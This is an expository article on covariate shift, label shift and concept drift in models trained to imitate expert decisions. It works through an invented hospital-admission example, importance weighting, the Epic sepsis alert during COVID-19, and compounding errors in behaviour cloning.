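# Covariate shift and concept drift in models trained to imitate human experts

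## How a model learns from expert decisions, and what can change afterwards

Covariate shift and concept drift are two ways the data a machine-learning model receives in use can come to differ from its training data. In covariate shift, the cases change but the relationship between a case and its label stays the same, while in concept drift that relationship changes. Both can affect any model that stays in use as conditions change, and they take a particular form in models built to imitate experts. An imitation model is trained on the recorded decisions of doctors, judges, content moderators, drivers or programmers, and for a new case it outputs the decision such an expert would probably have made. Its training target, the expert label, is the recorded decision, whether or not that decision was good.

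The running example is a hospital emergency department where doctors decide whether to admit each patient or send the patient home. The hospital trains a model on several years of those decisions. All figures for this hospital are invented.

### What training fits

X is the recorded input, here everything in the patient's file when the doctor decides, such as age, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and the complaint noted at the door. E is the expert's decision, here whether to admit the patient or send them home. U is the hidden context, meaning everything else that shaped the decision but was not recorded, such as how the patient looked, whether anyone was at home to help, and how many beds were free. Y is the true state or later outcome, here whether the patient needed hospital care. Y is often hard to establish, because a patient who recovers on the ward might have recovered at home too.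 Some expert tasks have no Y at all. For example, whether a post is offensive under a platform's policy may have no answer beyond what the moderators decide.

Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give the standard account of training. A loss function puts a cost on each mismatch between the model's output and the label, and training searches the functions that the model can represent for the one with the lowest average cost over the n records:

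(1/n) Σ loss(h(xᵢ), eᵢ)

An imitation model uses the same formula as the source text, except that the label is the expert's decision instead of the object's true class.

Models that output probabilities are usually trained with the log loss. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (Lemberger and Panico, 2020) explains that minimising this loss means picking the parameters under which the observed records are most likely. Suppose the doctors admitted a fraction q of all patients with the same file x, and the model outputs an admission probability p for that file. The average loss on those patients is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = q, where its derivative is zero. So a flexible enough model with enough records ends up at P(E | X), the rate at which doctors admitted patients with that file. If the model has to answer yes or no, its best output is the majority decision.

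That rate is an average over the hidden context u: P(E | X) = Σᵤ P(E | X, u) P(u | X). Suppose the doctors admit 80 per cent of patients with file x when beds are free and 40 per cent when the wards are full, and both conditions are equally common. The model outputs 0.6, which is not the doctors' admission rate in either condition.

Kouw and Loog give a statistical guarantee for this procedure. If a model is chosen from |H| candidate functions using n independent records, then with probability 1 − δ its true error rate exceeds its error rate on the records by at most √[(log |H| + log(2/δ)) / 2n]. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, this is about 2.3 percentage points. Both error rates count disagreements with E, and the bound applies only if new cases come from the same distribution as the records, because the inequality used to derive it doesn't cover any other distribution.

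### Agreement with the doctors and being right

Agreement is the share of cases in which the model's output equals the doctor's decision, E, and correctness is the share in which it equals the correct answer, Y. For a yes-or-no decision, the model is right exactly when it agrees with a doctor who is right or disagrees with one who is wrong. Extra agreement therefore raises correctness only if it comes from cases that the doctors got right.

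In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, doctors judge 900 correctly. A model differs from the doctors in 50 cases, 40 of which are among their 100 mistakes, so it is correct in 890 + 40 = 930 cases. Its builders then add the hour of arrival to the input, and the new version reproduces some poor habits of the night shift that the old version had averaged away. It differs from the doctors in only 10 cases, 5 of which are among their mistakes, so it is correct in 895 + 5 = 900. The change raises agreement with the doctors from 95 to 99 per cent but lowers accuracy from 93 to 90 per cent.

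Agreement with the doctors and correctness can also diverge over time. If the doctors adopt a better rule and the model isn't updated, agreement falls even though the model's advice is as good as before. If the doctors slip into a worse rule and the hospital retrains the model on their new decisions, agreement recovers but correctness drops. A hospital that tracks only agreement would wrongly conclude that the model had got worse in the first case and improved in the second.

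The formal definitions of shift come from works that use a single symbol, y, for the label. These definitions apply unchanged if E replaces y, but every "error" then means a disagreement with the doctors.

### Three kinds of shift

The records are a sample from a joint distribution P(X, E). Dataset shift is any difference between that distribution in training and in use. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

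P(X, E) = P(E | X) P(X) = P(X | E) P(E)

P(X) is the mix of patients, and P(E | X) is the doctors' practice for a given file. P(E) is how often they admit, and P(X | E) describes what patients typically look like in each group, admitted or sent home. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) connect the choice of factoring to the direction of cause and effect. Factoring by P(E | X) suits predicting effects from causes, and factoring by P(X | E) suits predicting causes from effects, such as inferring a disease from its symptoms. A doctor's decision is an effect of what is in the file (and of U), so P(E | X) P(X) is the more natural form for imitation.

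The definitions are then short:

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(E | X) stays the same.
- Label shift: P(E) changes and P(X | E) stays the same.
- Concept drift: P(E | X) changes over time.

As a numerical example, suppose each patient's file records only whether oxygen saturation is low or normal. In the training period, 200 of every 1,000 patients have low oxygen. The doctors admit 90 per cent of these patients and 10 per cent of the others. The model learns to output 0.9 for patients with low oxygen and 0.1 for the others, and it recommends admission whenever its output is above 0.5.

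| | Share of patients with low oxygen | Admission rate, low oxygen | Admission rate, normal oxygen | Admission rate, all patients | Low oxygen among the admitted | Low oxygen among those sent home | Agreement of the unchanged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training period | 20% | 90% | 10% | 26% | 69% | 3% | 90% |
| Covariate shift | 40% | 90% | 10% | 42% | 86% | 7% | 90% |
| Label shift | 37% | 97% | 26% | 52% | 69% | 3% | 83% |
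| Concept drift | 20% | 60% | 10% | 20% | 60% | 10% | 84% |

The covariate shift arises because a lung clinic nearby has closed and its patients now come to the hospital. The doctors treat each kind of patient as before. The overall admission rate rises from 26 to 42 per cent with no change in anybody's practice, and the model's outputs still match the doctors' rates. (That agreement stays at exactly 90 per cent is an accident of the figures, in which the doctors are equally predictable for both kinds of patient.)

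In the label shift, an influenza epidemic doubles the share of patients whom the doctors admit. On paper, the admitted patients look like those admitted before, and the patients sent home look like those sent home before. González and colleagues show that P(E | X) nevertheless changes, though they note that it sounds sensible to expect otherwise, since the meaning of "admit" has not changed. Lemberger and Panico derive the new probabilities by multiplying the old probability of each decision by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. The probability of admission rises from 90 to 97 per cent for low-oxygen patients and from 10 to 26 per cent for the others.

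P(E | X) can change even when no doctor has changed a rule, because the doctors can see illness that the file does not record. More of the patients with normal oxygen now have influenza, and the doctors recognise it at the bedside. If the doctors worked from the file alone, by a fixed rule, P(E | X) could not change. Label shift would then be possible only where every file led to one decision with certainty, and such a case also meets the definition of covariate shift. González and colleagues construct an example of this overlap, with two classes whose inputs never coincide.

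In the concept drift example, the hospital has begun to send some stable low-oxygen patients home with a monitor. The patient mix is unchanged, but the admission rate for low-oxygen patients falls from 90 to 60 per cent. This changes P(E | X), the quantity the model estimates, which is why Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, think concept drift is perhaps the hardest of the three shifts to adapt to. Kouw and Loog point out that correcting for covariate shift or label shift need not rely on full pairs of input and label from the new period, but correcting for a change in P(E | X) does.

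The overall admission rate changes in all three cases. A hospital manager would probably notice this change first, but it is not enough on its own to identify the kind of shift.

### The names and their history

The term concept drift comes from machine learning research in the 1980s. Schlimmer and Granger listed it among the key words of their 1986 journal article, *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*. In *Beyond incremental processing*, published the same year, they used weather prediction as an example. A low barometer reading only sometimes means rain, and for months after a volcanic eruption, good indicators of rain may become poor and poor ones useful. When a program makes a wrong prediction, it therefore has to distinguish a noisy case from the start of a change. They tested their program, STAGGER, on a concept whose definition they replaced twice during the run. Its accuracy dropped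 after each replacement, and it then learned the new definition.

Widmer and Kubat's *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, from the 1990s, attributes concept drift to hidden contexts. It describes a program that learned to recognize when a computer in a cluster was overloaded. Overload depended on the kind of work the machines were doing, but the program's input included only the lengths of various queues, so the correct interpretation of those lengths changed whenever the workload did. The kind of work is the hidden context, written as U in the notation above.

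Covariate shift is a concept from statistics. In a 2000 paper, Hidetoshi Shimodaira studied prediction when inputs follow a different distribution in use than in training. He proposed giving each training record an importance weight equal to the ratio of its input's probability in use to its probability in training.

The vocabulary never settled because more than one research community is involved. González and colleagues count seven other names for what they call prior probability shift, including label shift, target shift and global drift. For a change in P(y | X), the survey *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists real concept drift, concept shift, conditional shift and population drift, among other terms. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that some authors reserve "concept shift" for abrupt changes and "concept drift" for continuous ones.

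Most of these differences are harmless, but the disagreement over whether P(X) can change during concept drift affects how to interpret a result. Kouw and Loog, Lemberger and Panico, and Lee and colleagues all require P(X) to stay fixed while P(y | X) changes. *DenDrift* (2021), a paper on profiling the behaviour of computers, allows both to change at the same time. It also calls a change in the inputs alone "virtual" concept drift, which makes covariate shift a type of concept drift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) counts any change in the joint distribution as concept drift. Under these broader definitions, a detector that scores well on concept drift may have responded only to a new mix of patients.

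González and colleagues use the strict definition of concept drift, in which P(X) stays fixed, because if P(X) changes too, none of the four distributions need stay constant and the problem becomes essentially unlearnable. That is a good reason when designing an experiment, but it is less persuasive for a hospital, where the patient mix changes while doctors revise their practice. From here on, concept drift therefore means any change over time in P(E | X), whether or not P(X) also changes. A change in P(X) alone is covariate shift. A change in P(E) with P(X | E) fixed is still called label shift, although it nearly always changes P(E | X) as well.

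### Abrupt, gradual and recurring drift

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* describes a drift by the points where it starts and where it is complete. The distance between them is its width. Abrupt drift has zero width, as when the hospital issues a new protocol on 1 March and everyone follows it from that morning.

In gradual drift, the old rule and the new one coexist for a time. Widmer and Kubat model this with a function α that falls from 1 to 0 and gives the share of cases still decided by the old rule. If doctors switch one by one from admitting 90 per cent of low-oxygen patients to admitting 60 per cent, the recorded admission rate for these patients is 75 per cent when α = 0.5. Many authors distinguish this from incremental drift, in which a single rule changes step by step, as when the whole staff lowers its oxygen threshold a little every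 month. That might also produce a rate of 75 per cent halfway through, so the rate alone is not enough to tell whether the doctors are divided between two rules or all follow an intermediate one, though a record of which doctor decided each case could be. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) instead calls a drift incremental if every step leads further from the old concept and closer to the new one, so a steady conversion of the staff also counts as incremental.

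A concept can change too fast for any learner to follow. Widmer and Kubat cite the extreme case of one that flips at random between "always yes" and "always no" after every example. In their own experiments, their program detected sudden changes more easily than slow ones, because a slow change looks at first like varying amounts of noise.

In recurring drift, an old rule returns. Widmer and Kubat mention the four seasons. In an emergency department, crowded wards push doctors towards sending people home each winter. Sources disagree on whether such changes count as concept drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) restricts the term to unforeseeable changes and treats the yearly alternation of hot and cold as part of the concept. The classification also depends heavily on what the input contains. If the file includes the month and the records cover several years, P(E | X) already reflects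 the winter practice, and the arrival of January changes only which inputs appear. If the file omits the month, the same winter change in practice is concept drift.

### Everyday causes and formal terms

People who run such systems tend to explain a change by its cause, such as different circumstances, new norms or advances in medical knowledge. Each of these causes can produce more than one kind of shift.

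A change in context can produce any of the three shifts. The lung clinic's closure changed P(X), and the epidemic changed P(E) while P(X | E) stayed fixed. Full wards change P(E | X) through U, even if every doctor still applies the same rule about when a scarce bed is worth using.

A change in norms usually causes concept drift, as when a hospital sets a stricter standard for admission. Sometimes only the labelling convention changes. Kouw and Loog give the example of a prognosis model with the classes "remission" and "complications", where people later begin to count more conditions as complications. But if family doctors adopt a new norm of referring patients earlier, the hospital receives milder cases, which is covariate shift.

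If a trial shows that home monitoring is safe, doctors who act on it will admit fewer patients, which is concept drift. Doctors who have not heard of the trial will carry on as before, so P(X, E) does not change for them. The model still agrees with these doctors 90 per cent of the time, but its correctness falls when scored against current medical knowledge about Y. None of the three terms covers this situation, because they describe only X and E.

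The mapping also fails in the other direction. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) assigns covariate shift a single causal counterpart but divides a change in P(y | X) into target drift, confounder drift and structural drift. At the hospital, the fall from 90 to 60 per cent for low-oxygen patients could come from full wards, a stricter admission standard or the trial. The records of X and E would be identical in each case, but the hospital should respond differently depending on the cause. If the wards were full, the old rate will return when beds free up, and a model retrained in the meantime will give advice based on a temporary shortage. If the fall came from the trial, the old rate was wrong and the hospital should not expect to return to it. To identify the cause, the hospital needs information from outside those records, such as bed counts, the date of a guideline or an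 answer from the doctors.

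## When the cases change but the experts' rule does not

The closure of the lung clinic did not change how often the model agreed with the doctors, which is unusual. Most models do better on some kinds of case than on others, so a change in the mix changes their overall error. Suppose that 90 per cent of the patients in the training records are type A, younger adults with a single complaint, and 10 per cent are type B, elderly people with several chronic illnesses. The trained model disagrees with the doctors on 2 per cent of type A patients and 20 per cent of type B patients. If every disagreement counts as an error, its error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. Then a care home opens nearby, and half of all arrivals are now type B. The doctors' rule and the model are both unchanged, but the model's error rate rises to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%.

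The model is weaker on type B partly because training minimises the average loss over all the records, and nine in ten of them are type A. If the model is too simple to capture the doctors' rule for both types, it gets the lowest average loss by fitting type A closely and type B loosely. Even a flexible model has only 100 type B patients in every 1,000 records to learn from. Some of the 20 per cent may also come from the doctors themselves. If they admit 80 per cent of the type B patients with a given file and send the rest home because of information not in the file, a model that sees only the file will disagree with them on at least 20 per cent of those patients.

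Bayram and Ahmed (2023), in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, used artificial data to study the effect, so the true rule was a formula and could not drift. They drew 20,000 training cases from a bell-shaped distribution, then produced new cases by moving, stretching or rotating that distribution, and compared several standard classifiers. The models were strongly biased towards the region where training cases were dense. With two inputs, the most robust method, random forests (which take a vote among many decision trees), lost between 0.1 and 2.08 per cent on the two performance measures. With four inputs, most losses exceeded 25 per cent, which they attribute mainly to the complexity of the rule. Some losses were small because the rule was simpler for the new cases. In one test with two inputs, for example, most new cases lay in a region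 where the formula depends on only one of them. A large change in the inputs can therefore do little harm if the experts' rule is simple in the new region.

### Importance weighting

If P(E | X) stays the same, a hospital can calculate the error on the new mix from the old records. Let L(x) be the model's average loss on cases with input x, averaged over the decisions that doctors make for that input. Neither the model nor the doctors' practice has changed, so L(x) is the same in training and in use. Then:

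error in use = Σₓ p_use(x) L(x) = Σₓ p_train(x) · [p_use(x) / p_train(x)] · L(x) = Σₓ p_train(x) w(x) L(x)

The error in use is therefore the training error with each case weighted by w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x), Shimodaira's importance weight. The middle step multiplies and divides by p_train(x), so it is valid only under the support condition, which requires p_train(x) to be above zero for every input that can occur in use.

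In the example, type A patients get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 and type B patients get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted error is 0.9 × 0.556 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 20% = 1% + 10% = 11%, as before. The hospital could have calculated this from its old records in the week the care home opened, without asking a doctor to judge any new patients. The 11% still measures only how often the model disagrees with the doctors.

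The weights have a second use in training. Instead of the plain average loss, the hospital can minimise

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) loss(h(xᵢ), eᵢ)

so that the search for a good model treats each type B record as worth nine type A records. The choice between candidate models needs the same correction. Ordinary cross-validation scores each candidate on old records held back from training, and therefore favours whichever does best on the old mix. Weighting the held-back records removes nearly all of this bias.

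The correction covers only the change in inputs. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the identity for the whole joint distribution, where the weight is the product of a ratio for P(X) and a ratio for P(y | X). Under pure covariate shift the second ratio equals 1. If the doctors have also changed their practice, weights based on inputs alone do not correct the resulting error.

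Weighting also makes the average noisier, because a few heavily weighted records dominate it. The usual measure of this effect is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². If 900 of 1,000 training cases have weight 0.556 and the other 100 have weight 5, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 2,778, or about 360. The weighted records are roughly as informative about the new mix as 360 cases drawn from it directly.

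Even that figure can be optimistic because it doesn't account for where the errors fall, and here most fall on the heavily weighted type B patients. The standard error of the 11 per cent estimate is about 2.2 percentage points. With 1,000 newly judged patients from the new mix, it would be 1.0. About 200 such patients would give the same precision as all 1,000 weighted records.

### When weighting improves the model

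Whether to use the weights in training depends on whether the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the experts' decision rates exactly. Otherwise it is misspecified. Shimodaira proved in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) that, for a misspecified model, the best weight approaches the density ratio w(x) as the number of records grows. For a well-specified model, equal weights are best, as in ordinary training with the log loss (maximum likelihood). With a moderate number of records, the best choice lies between the two, and Shimodaira selects it with a criterion that estimates the expected loss.

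A very crude model that can output only one admission rate for everybody shows why. If the doctors admit 20% of type A patients and 60% of type B patients, the model is misspecified. Ordinary training gives 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 24%. Weighted training gives 40%, which is the best single rate for the new half-and-half mix but is still wrong for both types.

Now suppose the doctors admit 30 per cent of each type. The model is well specified, so both methods estimate the correct rate. Weighting has no bias to correct and only makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 records, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points for ordinary training and 2.4 points for weighted training, about what ordinary training would give with 360 records.

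Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, proves that a change in the mix of inputs does not change the best parameters when the model is well specified, meaning that some parameter setting gives the experts' true decision rate for every input. The true rate minimises the log loss for each input, so that setting minimises the average loss under any mix, old or new.

Shimodaira's result left two matters open. It described what happens as the number of records grows without limit, and it compared ordinary maximum likelihood only with weighted versions of itself, so some cleverer method might have beaten both. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, address both. They prove that with n records, once n is large enough, the excess loss of ordinary maximum likelihood in use is at most of order

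Tr(I_use · I_train⁻¹) / n

up to a logarithmic factor. I_train and I_use are Fisher information matrices, which measure how much a typical record from each mix reveals about the model's parameters. The trace, Tr, is large if the new cases depend on parameters about which the old records revealed little. Ge and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order for any method whatever, judged by its worst case over a range of possible true rules. No algorithm can therefore improve on ordinary maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in this setting.

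For a hospital model with a separate admission rate for each type, the trace is 0.5/0.9 + 0.5/0.1 = 5.56. Without the shift, it would be 2, the number of parameters. The change in mix multiplies the excess loss by about 2.8, even though the model is well specified. All type B records have the same weight, which cancels when the model computes the type B rate, so weighting cannot undo this increase and the hospital needs more type B records.

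The guarantee fails if the model is misspecified. Ge and colleagues show that weighted maximum likelihood is then the best possible method under certain worst-case forms of misspecification, if the weights have an upper limit. They still think the well-specified setting is increasingly the relevant one, because large modern models can represent almost any relationship. That argument is only partly convincing, because their theorem requires the number of records to exceed a threshold that depends on the number of parameters, and its basic version also requires the training loss to have a single minimum. A network with more parameters than records may be able to represent the doctors' rule and still meet neither condition.

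### Very large weights and very flexible models

Rare cases produce large weights. If type B patients had made up 1 per cent of the training records instead of 10, their weight would be 50, and the effective sample size of 1,000 records would fall from 360 to about 40. For continuous inputs, the weights may have no upper limit. In one test by Bayram and Ahmed, the new cases follow the same bell curve as the old ones, but with its centre moved by three standard deviations. The weight then grows exponentially in the direction of the move, and its average square is e⁹, about 8,100. Dividing 20,000 records by this gives an effective sample size between two and three. In another of their tests, the centre stays the same but the spread doubles along one axis, and the average squared weight is infinite.

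Learning theory for large weights depends heavily on this average square, the second moment. Ge and colleagues describe a 2010 result by Cortes and co-workers that bounds the error of weighted training at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of records. Ordinary maximum likelihood attains a faster rate of 1/n in the well-specified case, so halving the bound for weighted training takes four times as many records rather than twice as many. Ge and colleagues also describe work by Ma and co-workers (2023) on kernel regression, which fits smooth curves without assuming a formula for them. If the weights have an upper limit, unweighted kernel regression with a suitable penalty is optimal for many such problems. If the weights have no limit but a finite second moment, the optimal method uses weights and truncates the largest ones. Unpenalised fitting is provably worse for these problems, so the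 favourable result for plain maximum likelihood does not extend to them.

Truncating the weights makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias. Capping the type B weight at 3 raises the effective sample size from 360 to about 540. But type B patients then make up 37.5 per cent of the weighted records instead of 50, so the estimated error is 8.75 per cent when the true figure is 11.

In very flexible neural networks, weighting may hardly affect the final model. A network with more parameters than records can often reproduce every recorded decision. The loss on each record is then at or near zero, so multiplying it by 5 instead of 0.556 makes almost no difference. Many different networks fit all the records, and the weighted loss barely distinguishes between them. During training, the weights mostly affect how soon the network fits each record. They matter more if the builders stop training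 early or add a penalty on large parameters, because some records then keep a loss well above zero.

Builders of imitation models have a good reason to prevent memorisation. Two doctors may decide differently about patients with nearly identical files, and a network that reproduces both decisions has memorised the difference between the doctors. Preventing this also restores some of the effect of weighting, but the weights still cannot supply the missing information about type B patients.

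### Estimating the weights

The hospital rarely knows p_train(x) or p_use(x), but it can estimate the weights from its old and new files without any new decisions by doctors. The obvious method is to estimate both distributions separately and divide one by the other. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* reports that this tends to perform poorly because estimating a density is itself a hard problem. The difficulty grows with the number of inputs, and division can magnify the errors. Where old cases are rare, estimating p_train(x) as 0.001 instead of 0.002 doubles the weight.

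Training a classifier to distinguish old files from new ones avoids estimating either density:

1. Pool n_old files from the training records with n_new recent files. Leave out the doctors' decisions, and label each file only as old or new.
2. Train a classifier that outputs probabilities, such as logistic regression, to predict whether a file is new. Call its output c(x).
3. Convert each output into a weight: w(x) = (n_old / n_new) × c(x) / (1 − c(x)).
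4. On old files held back from the classifier, check that the weights average about 1, and compute the effective sample size.

The formula in the third step follows from counting files. Among pooled files with input x, the expected number of new ones is n_new × p_use(x) and the expected number of old ones is n_old × p_train(x). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that a file is new, and multiplying those odds by n_old / n_new leaves p_use(x) / p_train(x). With 1,000 files from each period, the pool contains 1,400 type A patients, of whom 500 are new, so the classifier should output 0.357 for them, which gives a weight of 0.556. The pool also contains 600 type B patients, of whom 500 are new, so the output should be 0.833 and the weight 5.

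The classifier's probabilities must be well calibrated, because small errors near 1 produce large errors in the weights. An output of 0.9 instead of 0.833 turns a weight of 5 into a weight of 9. The choice of inputs matters too. If the hospital has installed new software that formats the files differently, a classifier can recognise new files perfectly from the formatting, which has nothing to do with admission. The resulting weights would be extreme for no benefit. (High accuracy in telling old from new is also a sign that the inputs have changed, which is useful for monitoring.)

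Other methods do without a classifier. Kernel mean matching looks for weights that make the averages of the old files match those of the new files, across a large set of features defined by a similarity function. If the only feature were "type B", it would choose weights that raise the share of type B from 10 to 50 per cent. Direct ratio fitting learns the function w(x) directly. One version chooses the function that brings the reweighted old distribution as close as possible to the new one, and another minimises the squared error of the estimated ratio. Bayram and Ahmed regard heavy computation as the main drawback of the whole approach.

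Sometimes the builders have no files from the new setting. Bertsimas and colleagues faced this with models that predict whether cancer will return after surgery for colorectal tumours that have spread to the liver. They had data on patients from six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan. The more the patients at two hospitals differed, the worse a model trained at one was calibrated at the other, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. They used summary figures from a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier studies, as a stand-in for the wider population. Weighting towards those figures improved calibration in most settings and left the models' ability to rank patients by risk about the same. However, the models predicted recurrence, not a doctor's decision, and the main procedure weighted groups of patients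 by their predicted risk to match published recurrence rates. The result is therefore encouraging for weighting in general, but it isn't a test of correcting for covariate shift alone.

### Cases the experts never saw

Weighting can only make existing records count for more or less. Kouw and Loog ask whether data from adults could help train a system to diagnose heart disease in infants. If the records contain no infants, there are no infant records to weight more heavily.

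Suppose the emergency department has never treated children, and a nearby children's hospital closes. Arrivals are now 40 per cent type A, 40 per cent type B and 20 per cent children. The weights are 0.444 for type A and 4 for type B, and the weighted error is 0.8% + 8% = 8.8%. That figure omits the children, so the true error could be anywhere between 8.8 and 28.8 per cent, depending on how the model handles them. The average weight on the old records is 0.8 instead of 1, and the shortfall of 0.2 equals the share of patients the records don't cover. Forcing the weights to average 1 would remove this warning and give an estimated error of 11 per cent.

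A model may still do well on unseen cases if its form is right. If the doctors' admission rate rises with age along a simple curve, records of patients aged 20 to 70 may be enough to determine the curve at 80. Ordinary maximum likelihood can extrapolate in this way, which is consistent with the theorem of Ge and colleagues needing no upper limit on the weights. But this depends on the curve keeping the same form up to age 80, which the old records cannot confirm. A more flexible model assumes less about the curve and may output almost anything at that age.

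The claim that the doctors' rule has not changed is doubtful for the children, because these doctors have never decided such cases. They may have to consult a paediatrician or work out a practice as they go. The hospital needs to collect decisions about actual children or send those patients to a doctor without the model's advice. The same problem arises in driving if a model's small steering errors take the car to positions that no human driver recorded.

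### The sepsis alert and the COVID-19 pandemic

A well-known example of dataset shift in medicine is the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version as a logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters. Its inputs included whether the patient was receiving antibiotics. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alert off in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) explains that it had begun to raise spurious alerts as the pandemic changed the patient population.

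The increase in alerts was real and widespread. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Sepsis alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

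The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the patients who remained were sicker on average. Wong, Cao and colleagues note that this can explain the higher share, but the departure of healthier patients can explain only part of it. Even if no one who left had an alert, the daily count would have stayed at 953, or 14 per cent of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker new arrivals or from patients whose recorded condition had worsened.

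All of this is compatible with pure covariate shift. The alert was a fixed formula applied to recorded inputs, so such a large jump in alerts is evidence that the inputs had changed. It doesn't show whether a patient with given inputs was now more or less likely to have sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and in principle the extra alerts could all have been correct. In University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on both the letter and the count, gave sicker patients and dataset shift as two possible reasons for the jump.

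Finlayson and colleagues go further and write that the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis had fundamentally changed. Before 2020, fever in a hospital patient was often a sign of a bacterial infection, but in April 2020 it was often a sign of COVID-19. The probability of bacterial sepsis given the same temperature, pulse and blood pressure had therefore fallen, which is a change in P(Y | X) and not only in P(X). This is a clinical judgment, not a measurement, but it is plausible, and the chair of the committee that switched off the alert co-wrote the letter. This judgment is the main reason not to attribute the failure to covariate shift alone.

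The alert was already weak before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan, which HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) dates to between December 2018 and October 2019. The area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that a patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of receiving a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing would give 50%. Some of the spurious alerts in April 2020 would therefore have occurred in any year.

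The alert was not purely an imitation model either. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* objects that the developer defined sepsis by billing codes alone. These codes record human decisions that partly reflect how hospitals are paid. Finlayson and colleagues mention that differences in reimbursement have led to a measurable rise in documented sepsis. The model's inputs also include antibiotics, which reflect what doctors already suspect. If doctors began giving antibiotics to COVID-19 patients as a precaution, the scores would change even for patients in the same physical condition as before.

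Importance weighting could have made this alert worse. Suppose the hospital had compared files from 2019 and April 2020, found more fever in the new ones, and retrained the model with extra weight on old patients with fever. Their labels date from when fever more often meant bacterial infection, so the new model would have fitted the outdated relationship more closely. A check of the support condition might have found no problem, since some patients in 2019 had the same temperature, pulse and blood pressure as those in 2020. The earlier patients had different diseases, but the inputs look the same if the file doesn't record a COVID-19 test.

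## When the model's own actions change the cases it meets

In the hospital, the mix of patients changed for reasons unrelated to the model's recommendations. A model that drives a car affects its own inputs, because its steering determines where the car is a moment later and therefore what the camera records next. If it steers a little worse than the human drivers whose records it was trained on, it soon reaches positions on the road that those drivers rarely or never reached.

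Behaviour cloning does not account for this. It is ordinary supervised learning on recorded pairs of situations and expert actions, the same procedure that produced the admission model. Researchers call the situation a state, a rule for choosing an action in each state a policy, and the number of steps in a task its horizon, T. Training makes the model's policy, π, agree with the expert's policy, π*, in the states the expert visited, but in use the model has to act in the states that π leads to. The expert would still decide the same way in any given state, so this is a covariate shift, but one caused by the model itself.

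### Braking predicts braking

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that has to stop at a yellow light. A human driver may consider the timing of the light, the pedestrians nearby and which pedal they are already pressing. Drivers brake for many moments in a row, so in the records the previous action almost always matches the current one, and a model trained on those records comes to depend on the previous action.

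Suppose the records contain 1,000 decisions and the driver switches between braking and accelerating ten times. A model that has learned only to repeat the previous action, and nothing about traffic lights, agrees with the driver in 990 cases. It does equally well on held-back records, because the previous action there is still the driver's. On the road, the previous action is the model's own, so the model never switches. Depending on its first action, the car either accelerates through every red light or stays where it is.

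A real model would also use the light to some extent, but a milder version of the loop would remain. If the model brakes by mistake, that action becomes part of the next input and makes it more likely to brake again. Removing the previous action from the input may not fix this, because earlier actions also affect the rest of the state. For example, braking slows the car, and Spencer and colleagues cite a 2019 paper that found a correlation between speed and desired acceleration.

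### From one mistake to a quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee for behaviour cloning worsens with the square of the horizon. The argument is short. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let J be the expected total cost of a run, and let ε be the average rate at which the model disagrees with the expert in the states the expert visits. Over T steps, the chance that the model departs from the expert's course at any point is at most Tε. A run that departs can cost at most T more than the expert's run. Multiplying the two gives

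J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, at most one run in ten contains a mistake. Such a run adds at most 100 to the loss, so the expected extra loss is at most 10. If each mistake added only 1, for the step on which it happened, the expected extra loss would be Tε = 0.1.

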